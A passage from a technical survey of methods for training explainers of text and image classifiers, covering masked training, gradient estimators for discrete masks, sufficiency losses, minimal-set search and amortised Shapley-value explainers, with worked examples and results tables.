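Training the explainer on many texts doesn't correct for a quirk of *f* that is the same in every text. If *f* tends to predict positive whenever most of its input is mask symbols, an explainer can learn to keep almost nothing in positive reviews. Every such rationale would pass the sufficiency test because of the mask symbols, not the tokens it kept.

Brinner and Zarrieß's system is a compromise between freezing the classifier and training it with the explainer. One network outputs both a label and a mask. It then runs again on the masked text, where the embeddings of removed words are blended into that of a padding symbol, but this second run is used only to improve the masks. Because the classifier isn't trained to classify masked text, it can't learn to treat the pattern of removed words as a code for the label, but masked text also remains unlike the text it was trained on.

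### Training the model to accept missing tokens

Training the model on incomplete inputs removes the unfamiliarity. Hase and colleagues included every training text twice, once complete and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. The choice of replacement rule then made almost no difference.

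The models' rationales often scored worse after the extra training. With the same random search for rationales, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that ordinary models get inflated scores, because it is easy to find a mask that pushes their confidence to 0 or 1. The scores may also have fallen because the extra training teaches a model to find the label in whatever tokens are left, so that removing a few important ones matters less to it. If so, the training changed what the model relies on as well as how it handles missing tokens.

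Madsen and colleagues left half of each training batch complete and masked tokens in the other half, choosing a separate masking rate between 0% and 100% for each text. The model therefore saw many nearly empty inputs, which masking each token with a 50% chance would rarely produce. With RoBERTa on 16 datasets, this training did not reduce performance on complete texts. When every token was masked, the resulting models did as well as always guessing the most common class, while ordinary fine-tuned models did worse.

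They also check whether a masked input is familiar to the model by comparing its internal activations with those on validation data. Masked texts passed this test consistently only after masked training. Failing the test is a reason to discard the score, though passing doesn't prove that the input is familiar. Masked training needs roughly twice as many passes through the training data, and on two synthetic question-answering tasks up to three of five runs of the larger RoBERTa failed to converge. It also relies on the mask symbols used in pretraining models like BERT, so it doesn't carry over directly to models that generate text one token at a time.

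Bassan and colleagues object to random masking because it doesn't settle which tokens to mask or how many, and can hide the ones that matter. Their sufficient subset training uses the model's own rationales instead. The network has two outputs that share their hidden layers, a label $h_1(x)$ and a score between 0 and 1 for each feature, $h_2(x)$. Features that score at least 0.5 form the rationale *R*. The network then runs a second time with other values *z* in the complement. The loss has three parts:

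$$L = \mathrm{CE}(h_1(x), t) + \lambda \, \mathrm{CE}(h_1(x_R; z), \hat{y}) + \xi \, \|h_2(x)\|_1$$

CE is cross-entropy (the standard classification loss), *t* is the true label, and $\hat{y}$ is the label the network gave the full input. The middle term is a sufficiency loss, and the last term keeps rationales short. Bassan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and tuned only $\xi$. As $\xi$ approached zero, rationales settled at half the input, apparently because the scores start near the threshold and then hardly move. A rationale of that size doesn't mean the network needs half the input.

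The extra terms cost some accuracy on most tasks:

| Task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | +0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | −1.96 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | −4.7 |
| Film reviews | −0.87 to −0.89 |
| SNLI | −0.32 to −0.61 |

The image figures are for training against adversarial changes to the complement. For text, the range covers mask symbols and random words. The second run doubles the training computation, and the adversarial version needs even more.

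Training the classifier on the model's own rationales makes encoding possible again. The classifier shares most of its weights with the selector that chooses the masks, and nothing in the loss stops it from learning to use the choice of tokens as a signal of the label. On the digits, with random values in place of the unselected pixels, rationales averaged 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and preserved the label 99% of the time. The values of five pixels surrounded by noise are unlikely to identify a digit that reliably, so the classifier has probably learned something from how the selector chooses them. Training on random masks is less efficient but avoids this problem.

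By 2026, some researchers had made training on altered inputs part of the definition of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires interventions to be "valid", meaning that the model was trained on, or regularised for, the kind of altered input that the test uses. Zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks fail this condition for a standard model, so its output on them shows how it extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs. The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, learns language by reconstructing masked tokens, with anything from none to all of the text masked, so it trains on inputs with missing tokens from the start. It comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Since Steerling-8B has several other interpretability constraints, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of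 masking on performance.

A model trained on masked text learns to predict the label from the remaining tokens, much as EVAL-X does. With "Marlowe" masked, it may use "superb" to predict the label even if it ignores "superb" whenever the name is visible. The test then accurately describes the model's behaviour on incomplete reviews, but that behaviour can differ from its behaviour on complete ones.

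This training also replaces the model that people wanted explained. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) goes furthest in replacing it. The method uses importance scores from one classifier to extract snippets, then trains a new classifier on the snippets alone. As in other select-then-predict systems, the snippets are faithful to the new classifier, but the scores that picked them may not be faithful to the first one, so we still don't know which tokens the first classifier relies on.

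Masked training changes a model less, but the model may still use different words than before, even if its accuracy is the same. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites evidence that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input. Developers who apply masked training before release avoid this problem, because the model they explain is the one people use. But a copy retrained after release can't establish why a bank's original classifier turned down an applicant last year.

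## Getting small, discrete selections out of training

Gradient descent trains an explainer by computing how the loss would change if each of its weights changed slightly. This doesn't work when the explainer must either keep or drop each token. Suppose the explainer gives "Marlowe" a score of 0.30 and keeps only tokens that score above 0.50. Raising the score to 0.31 doesn't change the mask, so it doesn't change *f*'s output or the number of kept tokens either. The gradient is therefore zero, even if keeping the name would greatly lower the loss. Trying every mask instead is practical only for very short texts, since eight tokens allow 256 masks and each extra token doubles the number.

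Most remedies start by making the choice random. The explainer gives each token a probability $\pi$ of staying in, and training minimises the average loss over random masks. For a single token, that average is

$$\pi \, L_{\text{keep}} + (1 - \pi) \, L_{\text{drop}}$$

which changes smoothly with $\pi$ and so has a useful gradient. For a whole sentence the average covers too many masks to compute, and training has to estimate the gradient from a few samples.

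### REINFORCE

REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, samples a mask *z*, runs *f* on the masked input, and makes masks with a low loss more likely. It rests on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[L(z)] = \mathbb{E}\left[L(z) \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\right]$$

The right-hand side needs only the value of the loss, so the method works even when *f*'s gradients are unavailable. Its estimates are correct on average, but single estimates can be far off. Suppose the mask keeps "superb" half the time, and the loss is 0.1 with the word and 0.5 without it. The true gradient with respect to the word's score (here, its log-odds of staying in) is −0.10. A sample that drops the word gives an estimate of 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. A sample that keeps it gives 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.05, which has the wrong sign, so half of the samples push the explainer in the wrong direction.

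Subtracting the average loss of 0.3 from each loss first makes both estimates exactly −0.10. This correction is called a control variate. It works less well on a real sentence, where the loss also depends on which other words the random mask kept, but it can still make a large difference. Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour (2024), in *Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling*, selected 30 pixels from images of handwritten digits and trained a classifier on them. Accuracy was 63% with plain REINFORCE and 92% with control variates.

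### Concrete and Hard Concrete masks

If *f*'s gradients are available, training can use them. The Concrete distribution, also known as Gumbel-softmax, replaces the coin flip with a number between 0 and 1:

$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1 - u) + \log \alpha}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\log \alpha$ is the explainer's score for the token, *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is the temperature. Since all the randomness comes from *u*, the mask is a differentiable function of the score, and the gradient can pass from *f*'s output through the mask to the score. A lower temperature pushes samples towards 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the formula becomes a coin flip again and the gradient disappears.

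L2X uses a version of Gumbel-softmax to choose *k* tokens. It makes *k* independent draws of one token each, so it can pick the same token twice. Chen and colleagues chose this method over REINFORCE because its estimates vary less. In Wijk and colleagues' results on the digits, however, REINFORCE with control variates did slightly better than Gumbel-softmax, which reached 90%, well above plain REINFORCE. They trained the classifier along with the selection, so the ranking may differ for a frozen model.

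A Concrete sample is never exactly 0, so *f* always receives some trace of every token. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this for a different purpose, which was to remove weights from neural networks. Their Hard Concrete distribution stretches each sample to a slightly wider range, for example from −0.1 to 1.1, and then clips anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With $\log \alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$:

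| Random number *u* | Concrete sample | After stretching | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.998 | 1.10 | 1 |

The size of the rationale also becomes differentiable. If the stretched range runs from $\gamma$ to $\zeta$, the probability that a token's mask entry is not zero is

$$P(z \neq 0) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\log \alpha - \beta \log \frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

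which is 0.90 for the token in the table. Adding these probabilities over all tokens gives the expected number of kept tokens, with no sampling at all. The price is that a clipped sample passes no gradient from *f* to that token's score, so training learns from *f*'s response only through samples that land strictly between 0 and 1.

DiffMask uses this distribution but clips it only at 0, because De Cao and colleagues care only whether a mask entry is zero. They point out that any non-zero value, however small, may leak information about the token. After training, a token's importance score is the probability that its mask entry is non-zero.

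A fourth option, the straight-through estimator, runs *f* on an exact 0-or-1 mask but computes the gradient as if the mask were soft. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this to choose *k* attention heads in a frozen model, with the formula

$$m = \mathrm{hard}(s) + s - \mathrm{stopgrad}(s)$$

The function "hard" returns 1 for the *k* highest scores and 0 for the rest, and "stopgrad" treats its argument as a constant. The last two terms cancel in the forward pass, so *m* is exactly 0 or 1, but the gradient flows only through the soft score *s*. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) explains that the estimate is biased because it replaces the derivative of the sampling step with a convenient substitute. In practice, it can still work better than giving dropped tokens no training signal. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) found that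 with purely hard masks, gradients reached only the image regions already selected. Training could shrink a region but not expand it, and on chest X-rays the selection often collapsed onto the left lung. The straight-through version produced larger, more complete regions.

### DiffMask against exact search

De Cao and colleagues compared Hard Concrete masks with REINFORCE on a task small enough for exact search. They trained a small recurrent network to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences and used only sentences of up to 25 words, about 54% of the data. They applied both methods separately to each sentence to find the smallest set of words that preserved the prediction. REINFORCE used a moving average as its control variate.

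| | DiffMask | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Precision against exact search | 81% | 75% |
| Recall | 86% | 81% |
| F1 | 81% | 74% |
| Sentences with an optimal selection | 33% | 9% |
| Share of words kept | 31% | 33% |

DiffMask was clearly the better optimiser, though it still missed the optimum in two-thirds of short sentences. Stronger control variates might have narrowed the gap, given how much they mattered in Wijk and colleagues' tests. The comparison also involves no trained explainer, and its target is the exact search, which suffers from hindsight bias. A method that scores higher here is better at minimising the loss, but its rationales are not necessarily more faithful.

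### Four loss terms for a DNA classifier

Even with good gradients, developers have to decide how much each part of the loss should count. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, trained an explainer for a frozen classifier of DNA sequences. The classifier reads 250 tokens of six DNA letters each, and predicts which of 4 superkingdoms (such as bacteria or viruses), 55 phyla and 1,878 genera the sequence comes from. The explainer outputs a soft mask for each class, and its loss adds four terms, each with a weight of 1:

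- **Classification.** The classifier should still predict the right class from the masked sequence. This is a sufficiency loss, except that the target is the true label and not the classifier's own output.
- **Entropy.** When the mask is inverted, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, the classifier should be as uncertain as possible. This is a necessity term whose target is an equal probability for every class.
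- **Area.** The average mask value should be low, and the mask should cover at least one fixed share of the sequence and at most another. The average for the wrong classes' masks should be low too.
- **Smoothness.** Neighbouring tokens should have similar mask values.

The design comes from *What You See is What You Classify*, a 2022 paper on images by Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues. The paper added the area term because keeping the whole image would satisfy the first two terms.

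Stalder and colleagues chose true labels so that the explainer would also learn about classes the classifier misses. They assume the classifier performs very well on the training data. The DNA classifier gets 99% of superkingdoms right on test data, but only 72% of genera. When it predicts the wrong genus, the first term rewards the explainer for finding evidence of the correct one, whereas a faithful rationale would show what led to the wrong prediction.

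Equal weights don't give the terms equal influence. The entropy term divides by the number of classes, so as written it can range from 0 to −0.35 for 4 superkingdoms but only from 0 to −0.004 for 1,878 genera. At the genus level, a rise of 0.004 in the average mask value would cancel the entropy term's largest possible gain.

The smoothness term can also add tokens that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose a classifier relies on "Marlowe" and "superb" but not on the "is" between them. Keeping just the two words incurs a penalty of 2/8 for average mask value and 3/8 for smoothness, because the mask changes three times along the eight-word sentence. The penalties for keeping "Marlowe is superb" are 3/8 and 1/8, which give a lower total. The longer phrase is easier to read, but it includes a word the classifier doesn't rely on.

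### What a soft mask leaks

Berman and colleagues tested the masks as trained and after rounding every value to 0 or 1. The figures below are balanced accuracies, which give every class equal weight:

| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
| Soft mask | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| Rounded mask | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |
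| Inverted soft mask | 46.7% | 28.2% | 5.7% |
| Inverted rounded mask | 44.9% | 26.2% | 4.9% |

With soft masks, the classifier does almost as well as on the full sequence. But the average mask value is 0.73 and few values are close to 0, so the classifier still receives some information from nearly every token. Rounding the mask values keeps only the 67% of tokens with values above 0.5, and superkingdom accuracy falls by 22 points. Many of the low-valued tokens are therefore relevant to the classifier.

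The leak occurs because the mask multiplies a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token, by the mask value. This shrinks the vector without changing its direction, so the classifier can still identify the token. Berman and colleagues see the unchanged direction as an advantage, since a shrunken "apple" still means apple but has less influence. Many transformers also contain a step called layer normalization, which *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) models as rescaling each token's vector to length 1. For example, the vector (3, 4) and the same vector at a quarter of its size, (0.75, 1), both become (0.6, 0.8). A network that applied this step directly to the masked embeddings would undo any mask value except an exact 0. Real transformers have other connections that can preserve some of the shrinkage, and Berman and colleagues did not measure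 how much of it their classifier undoes.

Part of the fall after rounding might come from the blanks, which are unfamiliar to the classifier. To check this, they cut the sequences into kept and removed stretches and classified each stretch without any blanks. Superkingdom accuracy was 70.0% for kept stretches and 47.1% for removed ones, close to the results for rounded masks, so blanks are probably not the main cause. The masks favour the more informative stretches, but the rounded mask keeps twice as many tokens as its inverse and would probably do better even if its tokens were chosen at random. The published results include no random masks of the same size, which would have settled this.

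Berman and colleagues compared the explainer with LIME on speed and on one example. LIME took 26 seconds per sequence for each of the three levels, or about a month per level for the 103,638 test sequences on one machine. The explainer needed 15 hours and 40 minutes of training and 20 minutes for the whole test set. In the example, LIME's important tokens were scattered along the sequence, and they found the explainer's continuous stretches easier to interpret. The smoothness term makes the explainer select continuous stretches whether or not the classifier uses the tokens that way. Berman and colleagues did not score LIME on faithfulness, so the comparison can't show which method describes the classifier better.

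Four-term losses don't always produce such soft masks. Stalder and colleagues describe their masks as effectively binary. For photographs of people, a frozen classifier gave "person" an average probability of 69% on the full image and 71% on the masked one, averaged over nine thresholds for turning the mask into 0s and 1s. For cats, the probability fell from 73% to 61%. These changes are much smaller than those for DNA, perhaps because an object in a photograph is usually one connected region.

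*Hide&Seek* keeps soft masks but mixes each feature with a random value from the data, so a mask value of 0.25 gives a quarter of the original and three-quarters noise. Rescaling can't recover the original value, because it amplifies the noise too. The method also raises the size penalty gradually, reaching a quarter of the final weight halfway through training, because a heavy penalty early on can trap the explainer in a poor solution. However, its predictor learns alongside the explainer, and a frozen model may respond badly to such mixtures. With any training method, users can check a soft mask by rounding it and running *f* once more.

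### Smallest and minimal

A size penalty pushes training towards the smallest sufficient set of tokens. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any token makes it insufficient, and a minimal set can be larger than the smallest one. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its disks fail, or if the first disk and the CPU fail. The smallest sufficient set of faults is {power}. The sets {first disk, second disk} and {first disk, CPU} are also minimal, because neither fault in either pair is enough by itself. The set {power, first disk} is the same size as these pairs but isn't minimal, because the disk fault is redundant. An engineer who fixed only the power supply would leave two other ways the server could fail.

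A simple procedure finds one minimal set by starting with all the tokens, trying to remove each in turn, and leaving out any whose removal keeps the set sufficient. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) sets out this procedure for sets that must guarantee the prediction in every context. The result can depend on the order in which tokens are tried. In the earlier three-token model, trying "good" first gives {not, dull}, and trying "dull" first gives {not, good}. The number of minimal sets can also grow exponentially with the number of features, so listing them all may be impractical.

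For neural networks, even one minimal set can be hard to find, because each step of the search has to check whether a set is sufficient. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a minimal set for a single prediction, even if the set only has to preserve the prediction in a given share of contexts drawn from a dataset. A trained explainer avoids this search, but the sets it selects aren't guaranteed to be sufficient or minimal.

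### Rewarding proposals as a group

Tsui and colleagues train a network to propose many sets and recover as many of the minimal ones as possible. A test called the verifier accepts a proposal if it is sufficient and rejects it otherwise. They prove that for any problem with at least three elements, some sufficiency rule with two or more minimal sets defeats each of three common approaches:

- **Maximising the average reward per proposal.** The network can do this by proposing a single highest-reward set every time, so it misses the others. A size penalty makes that set the smallest one.
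- **Proposing sets in proportion to their reward.** If the reward depends only on whether a set passes and how large it is, {power, first disk} earns as much as {first disk, second disk}. More generally, a reward computed from one proposal can't reflect whether a smaller part of it would also pass.
- **Maximising the chance of success.** The network can always propose everything, which passes whenever any set does.

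Their method, MWRL, compares proposals within a batch instead. It assumes that adding elements to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so each accepted proposal shows that all its supersets are sufficient too. A proposal *i* earns credit only for supersets that no other accepted proposal in the batch covers:

$$A_i = \mu\left(\uparrow\! S_i \setminus U_{-i}\right)$$

Here $\uparrow\! S_i$ is the proposal's set $S_i$ together with all its supersets, $U_{-i}$ is everything that the other accepted proposals cover, and $\mu$ gives each set a weight. The weight is the probability of drawing that set if each element had a 70% chance of inclusion, so all the sets that contain *n* particular elements weigh $0.7^n$ together. For a batch of three proposals about the server:

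| Proposal | Weight of all it covers | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| {power} | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| {power, first disk} | 0.49 | 0 |
| {first disk, second disk} | 0.49 | 0.147 |

The padded proposal gets no credit because {power} already covers all its supersets. The pair of disks gets a credit of 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.147 for the supersets that lack power. If a later batch also contained {first disk, CPU}, that set would get credit for new supersets. The rule therefore rewards both removing redundant elements and finding alternatives.

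MWRL assumes that any superset of a sufficient set is also sufficient, which limits how it could be applied to tokens. The assumption holds if a rationale has to guarantee the prediction in every context, since fixing more tokens can't break a guarantee. But it fails under the usual test, which replaces unselected tokens with blanks. In the three-token model, {dull} passes that test and {good, dull} does not, so MWRL would give {dull} credit for an insufficient superset.

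Tsui and colleagues first tested the method on logical formulas with 14 variables, where they could list every minimal set. There were 18.1 per formula on average. The table compares MWRL with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and GFlowNet, which samples sets in proportion to their reward:

| Method | Accepted proposals that were minimal | Minimal sets found | Average proposal size |
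|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward for success only | 0% | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| PPO with a size penalty | 100% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| GFlowNet with a size penalty | 7% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| MWRL | 76% | 12.1 | 4.0 |

MWRL found about two-thirds of the minimal sets. PPO's results largely matched the theory. It proposed nearly everything without a size penalty, and little besides the smallest set when the penalty was added.

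A second experiment is closer to training an explainer, because one network had to handle inputs that were not in its training data. Given a pair of chemicals, the network proposed which of 14 reaction conditions to change to reach a target yield. It recovered 48% of the minimal sets for new pairs, compared with 67% for networks trained separately on each pair. The verifier looked up reactions in a table that Tsui and colleagues had partly built from chemical rules, and counted any missing reaction as a failure.

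The third experiment selected internal components of a frozen language model, Qwen3-1.7B, rather than input tokens. The candidates were its 476 attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers' other main component). To test a selection, Tsui and colleagues gave every other component the activation it had on a different prompt. The selection passed if the output's divergence from the original was less than a fifth of the divergence with all components replaced. Here, adding components to a passing selection sometimes made it fail, so they counted only passing selections that failed when any single component was removed.

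On ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, MWRL found an average of 8.9 such selections per subject, while ACDC, an earlier method that removes components one at a time, returned one. On new questions, MWRL's selections scored 0.38 and ACDC's scored 0.42, where 1 means behaving like the full model and 0 means doing no better than replacing everything. Selections had to score above 0.8 on the search prompts to pass the verifier, so much of their sufficiency was specific to those prompts.

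## Training on measured effects of interventions

Developers can also train an explainer that doesn't output a mask. They remove a token such as "Marlowe", record how *f* responds, and train a network to predict that response from the full sentence. The recorded responses act as labels, so training needs no gradient through a mask or through *f*. Some of these explainers output a score for every token, and others predict what *f* would answer if certain tokens were removed. CAuSE, a 2025 system, writes its explanation as a sentence.

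### A score for every token

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, measure how much worse *f* predicts without each token. If $L$ is the classifier's own loss, $y$ is the true label and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token *i*, the explainer's target is

$$\omega_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j} \quad \text{with } \Delta_i = L(y, f(x_{\setminus i})) - L(y, f(x))$$

The explainer outputs one share per token, and training minimises the KL divergence between the targets and these shares. Suppose the Marlowe review is in fact positive. With the earlier invented probabilities, the cross-entropy loss is 0.08 on the full sentence, 0.89 without "Marlowe" and 0.14 without "superb". If removing any other word does not change the loss, the targets are 0.94 for "Marlowe" and 0.06 for "superb".

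Computing the targets takes one run of *f* per token plus one for the full input, or about 2.3 million runs for 10,000 reviews of 231 words. *f* only has to return outputs, so it can be any kind of model, including one without gradients.

Because the loss uses the true label, the target measures each token's contribution to accuracy. If *f* wrongly classified a negative review as positive because of "Marlowe", removing the name would lower the loss, so "Marlowe" would get a negative $\Delta$ despite causing the prediction. Replacing $y$ with *f*'s predicted label would fix this. But Schwab and Karlen point out that anyone who has the label can compute the targets directly. Since *f*'s predicted label is always available, an explainer trained on it would mainly save computation.

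Removing one token at a time also misses repeated evidence. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train on *f*'s response to random subsets of the input instead. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the tokens in $S$ are available, and let $\phi_i(x)$ be the explainer's scores. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_x \, \mathbb{E}_S \left( v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x) \right)^2$$

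The scores for all tokens must add up to the difference between the output on the full input and the output with every token removed. The sampling favours very small and very large subsets. With this sampling, a flexible enough explainer trained on enough data outputs exact Shapley values, even though no Shapley values are computed for its training.

Exact Shapley values can still mislead. In the earlier three-token model, the input "good, not, dull" has a score of −3, made up of 0 for "good", −2 for "not" and −1 for "dull". "Good" gets 0 because its opposite effects with and without "not" cancel out. Deleting "good" moves the score from −3 to −1, but its value of 0 could wrongly suggest that the model ignores the word. The loss can't reach zero here either, because the sum of the exact values differs from the model's score by 2 on four of the six subsets with one or two tokens.

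FastSHAP also needs a rule for handling missing tokens. By default, it trains a surrogate network to reproduce *f*'s output from incomplete inputs, much as EVAL-X learns to predict labels from them, so its scores can likewise assign importance to words that *f* ignores. Developers can use a simple replacement rule instead. Jethani and colleagues tried three rules on a bank's marketing data and found that methods that compute scores separately for each input needed at least 200 model runs to match one pass of the explainer.

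They also ranked regions of 1,000 photographs by importance, then measured how often a classifier still gave *f*'s original label as they removed or added the top regions. The figures are averages over all amounts removed or added:

| Method | Agreement, top regions removed (lower is better) | Agreement, top regions added (higher is better) | Minutes for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
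| CXPlain | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| SHAP, computed per image with the same surrogate | 0.61 | 0.82 | 586 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

FastSHAP took another 146 minutes to train, and CXPlain took 93. The classifier in this test was a separate network from both *f* and the surrogate. It was trained to imitate *f* on random subsets, so the results depend on how well it imitates *f*.

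### Inputs on which these explainers fail

A fast explainer can do well on average but badly on a particular input. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a pizza review that a classifier labelled negative. Shapley values computed using a lot of computation gave weight to "not amazing", but the trained explainer missed that phrase and highlighted "Better than", from the opening remark that the pizza beats most chains.

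They propose two warning signals. The first is how much the scores vary when the explainer is trained 20 times with different random seeds. The second is the explainer's error, as predicted by a separate network. Schwab and Karlen had earlier trained copies of CXPlain on resampled data and found that, even with only five copies, the copies disagreed more about pixels that CXPlain ranked wrongly.

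The signals work well on text. The explainer's mean squared error on restaurant and business reviews was 0.11 overall, but below 0.07 on the half that looked safest. On a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, the error fell from 0.032 to 0.007. The learned signal found bad explanations almost as well as sorting them by their true error did.

For the doubtful inputs, Monteiro Paes and colleagues run the classifier on some altered copies to roughly estimate the Shapley values, then average these estimates with the explainer's scores. They fit the weights of the average separately for each level of uncertainty. On the toxicity data, the average had less error than the explainer's scores, even though the rough estimates alone had more.

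All these errors are distances from Shapley values, so scores with a low error still obscure whatever Shapley values obscure, such as the role of "good" in the three-token model. The copies can also all make the same mistake. Still, a test on the classifier itself gave an encouraging result. When 60% of the reviews got averaged scores, removing the top-ranked tokens reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing the tokens with the highest Shapley values from the compute-intensive method.

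### Predicting the new answer

An explainer can also state the result of an intervention directly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a language model to predict whether removing given tokens would change a target model's answer, and what the new answer would be. Only the explainer's weights change, so even when a model "explains itself", the explainer is a fine-tuned copy describing the frozen original.

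The removed tokens were hints added to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, such as "Hint: The answer is B", with the letter chosen at random. The researchers ran the target with and without the hint, and trained the explainer to output the result as text. Each of the two targets, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, had 12,642 training questions and 1,395 test questions. Removing the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer on 67% of the test questions. Llama-3.1-8B was given a weaker hint, which presented the letter as the answer to a previous, unrelated question, and removing it changed the model's answer on 37%.

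The table shows how often the explainer got both parts right:

| Explainer | Target: Qwen3-8B | Target: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 63.8% |
| The target itself, untrained | 8.9% | 8.1% |

Training made a large difference. Without it, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Each model's own copy also explained it best, by 25 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama. Li and colleagues call this advantage "privileged access" to a model's own internals.

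The Qwen result may have a simpler explanation. About three-quarters of the random hints should have differed from the answer Qwen would have given without them, and removing the hint changed 67% of its answers, so Qwen followed nearly every hint that differed from its own answer. An explainer could therefore score about 92% by answering the question without the hint and predicting a change whenever its answer differed from the hint. A copy of Qwen is well placed to do this because it already gives much the same answers, whereas Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. Predictions made this way are just as useful, but they don't require any insight into how Qwen processed the hint. Li and colleagues note that the task resembles earlier tests of whether models can predict their own outputs.

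In a harder task, the researchers change the target's hidden states instead of its tokens. As the target processes "Paris is the capital of", they replace its hidden states for one token with those from "Rome is the capital of". Qwen predicted the result for itself 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama. But a version of the Qwen explainer that never received the inserted hidden state still reached 59.9%, so most of the original explainer's success came from the text and the location of the change.

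The hint experiment covers one kind of removal, always at the end of a question. It doesn't show that such an explainer could predict the effect of deleting "Marlowe" from a review, or choose which tokens to ask about.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Replacing a hidden state with its value from another input is called an interchange intervention. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and stores their sum in a particular hidden state. On the input 1, 3, 5 that state would hold 4, and on 4, 5, 6 it would hold 9. To test this, a researcher runs the network on 1, 3, 5 but replaces that hidden state with its value from 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 9 to 14.

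The simpler description is a causal abstraction of the network if such swaps have matching effects in both for every input. This test is stricter than comparing outputs, because a network can get every sum right and still fail it.

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a proxy for a frozen classifier of restaurant reviews by swapping hidden states. People had edited the reviews to change one aspect, for example from good service to bad. The classifier's output on the edited review was the target. The researchers trained the proxy to match this target when run on the original review, with the hidden states reserved for "service" replaced by those from another review that complained about service. After training, the proxy can estimate how bad service would change the classifier's output on a review that nobody has edited.

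### CAuSE: a sentence as the explanation

Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, use swaps to train an explainer that writes sentences about a frozen classifier of images with text. The classifier has an encoder, which turns the input into a vector *c*, and a head $C_1$, which turns *c* into class probabilities. The explainer contains a small language model, GPT-2, and a second head $C_2$ with the same architecture as $C_1$. One training step, with their illustrative probabilities, goes as follows:

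1. A small network converts *c* into GPT-2's first input. The language-modelling loss penalises GPT-2 for giving a low probability to each next word of a reference explanation.
2. An aggregator adds up GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary across all positions in the sentence, then compresses the totals into a vector the size of *c*. $C_2$ turns this into class probabilities. The teacher-student loss is the divergence between the two heads' outputs. If $C_1$ gives (0.10, 0.82, 0.08) and $C_2$ gives (0.20, 0.65, 0.15), the loss is 0.071 with natural logarithms.
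3. Both heads process another input, but the training code overwrites a random 20% of the neurons in each head with their values from the original input. $C_1$ now gives (0.56, 0.24, 0.20) and $C_2$ gives (0.36, 0.33, 0.31). The divergence, 0.083, is the interchange-intervention loss.
4. A further term penalises differences between the weights of $C_1$ and $C_2$.

The total loss is the sum of all four, and training updates only the explainer. After training, the developers discard the aggregator and $C_2$ and keep the part that writes sentences.

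People wrote the reference explanations, except those for a dataset of hateful memes, which GPT-4o wrote and people checked. The explanations give reasons for the correct label, but the classifier may have relied on different reasons. When the classifier was wrong, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained the explainer to reproduce the predicted label without any reference reason, so the explainer had no examples of how to explain a mistake.

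Their main faithfulness score measures whether the explainer's label follows the classifier's when the input changes. They find the nearest test example in a different class, shift *c* until $C_1$ predicts that class, and check whether the explainer switches too. The score also counts how often the explainer names a recognisable class at all. Results for two of the four classifiers, with 100 as the maximum:

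| Classifier and dataset | Language-modelling loss only | With teacher-student loss | All losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA, hateful memes | 4.5 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| FLAVA, image and sentence | 63.2 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
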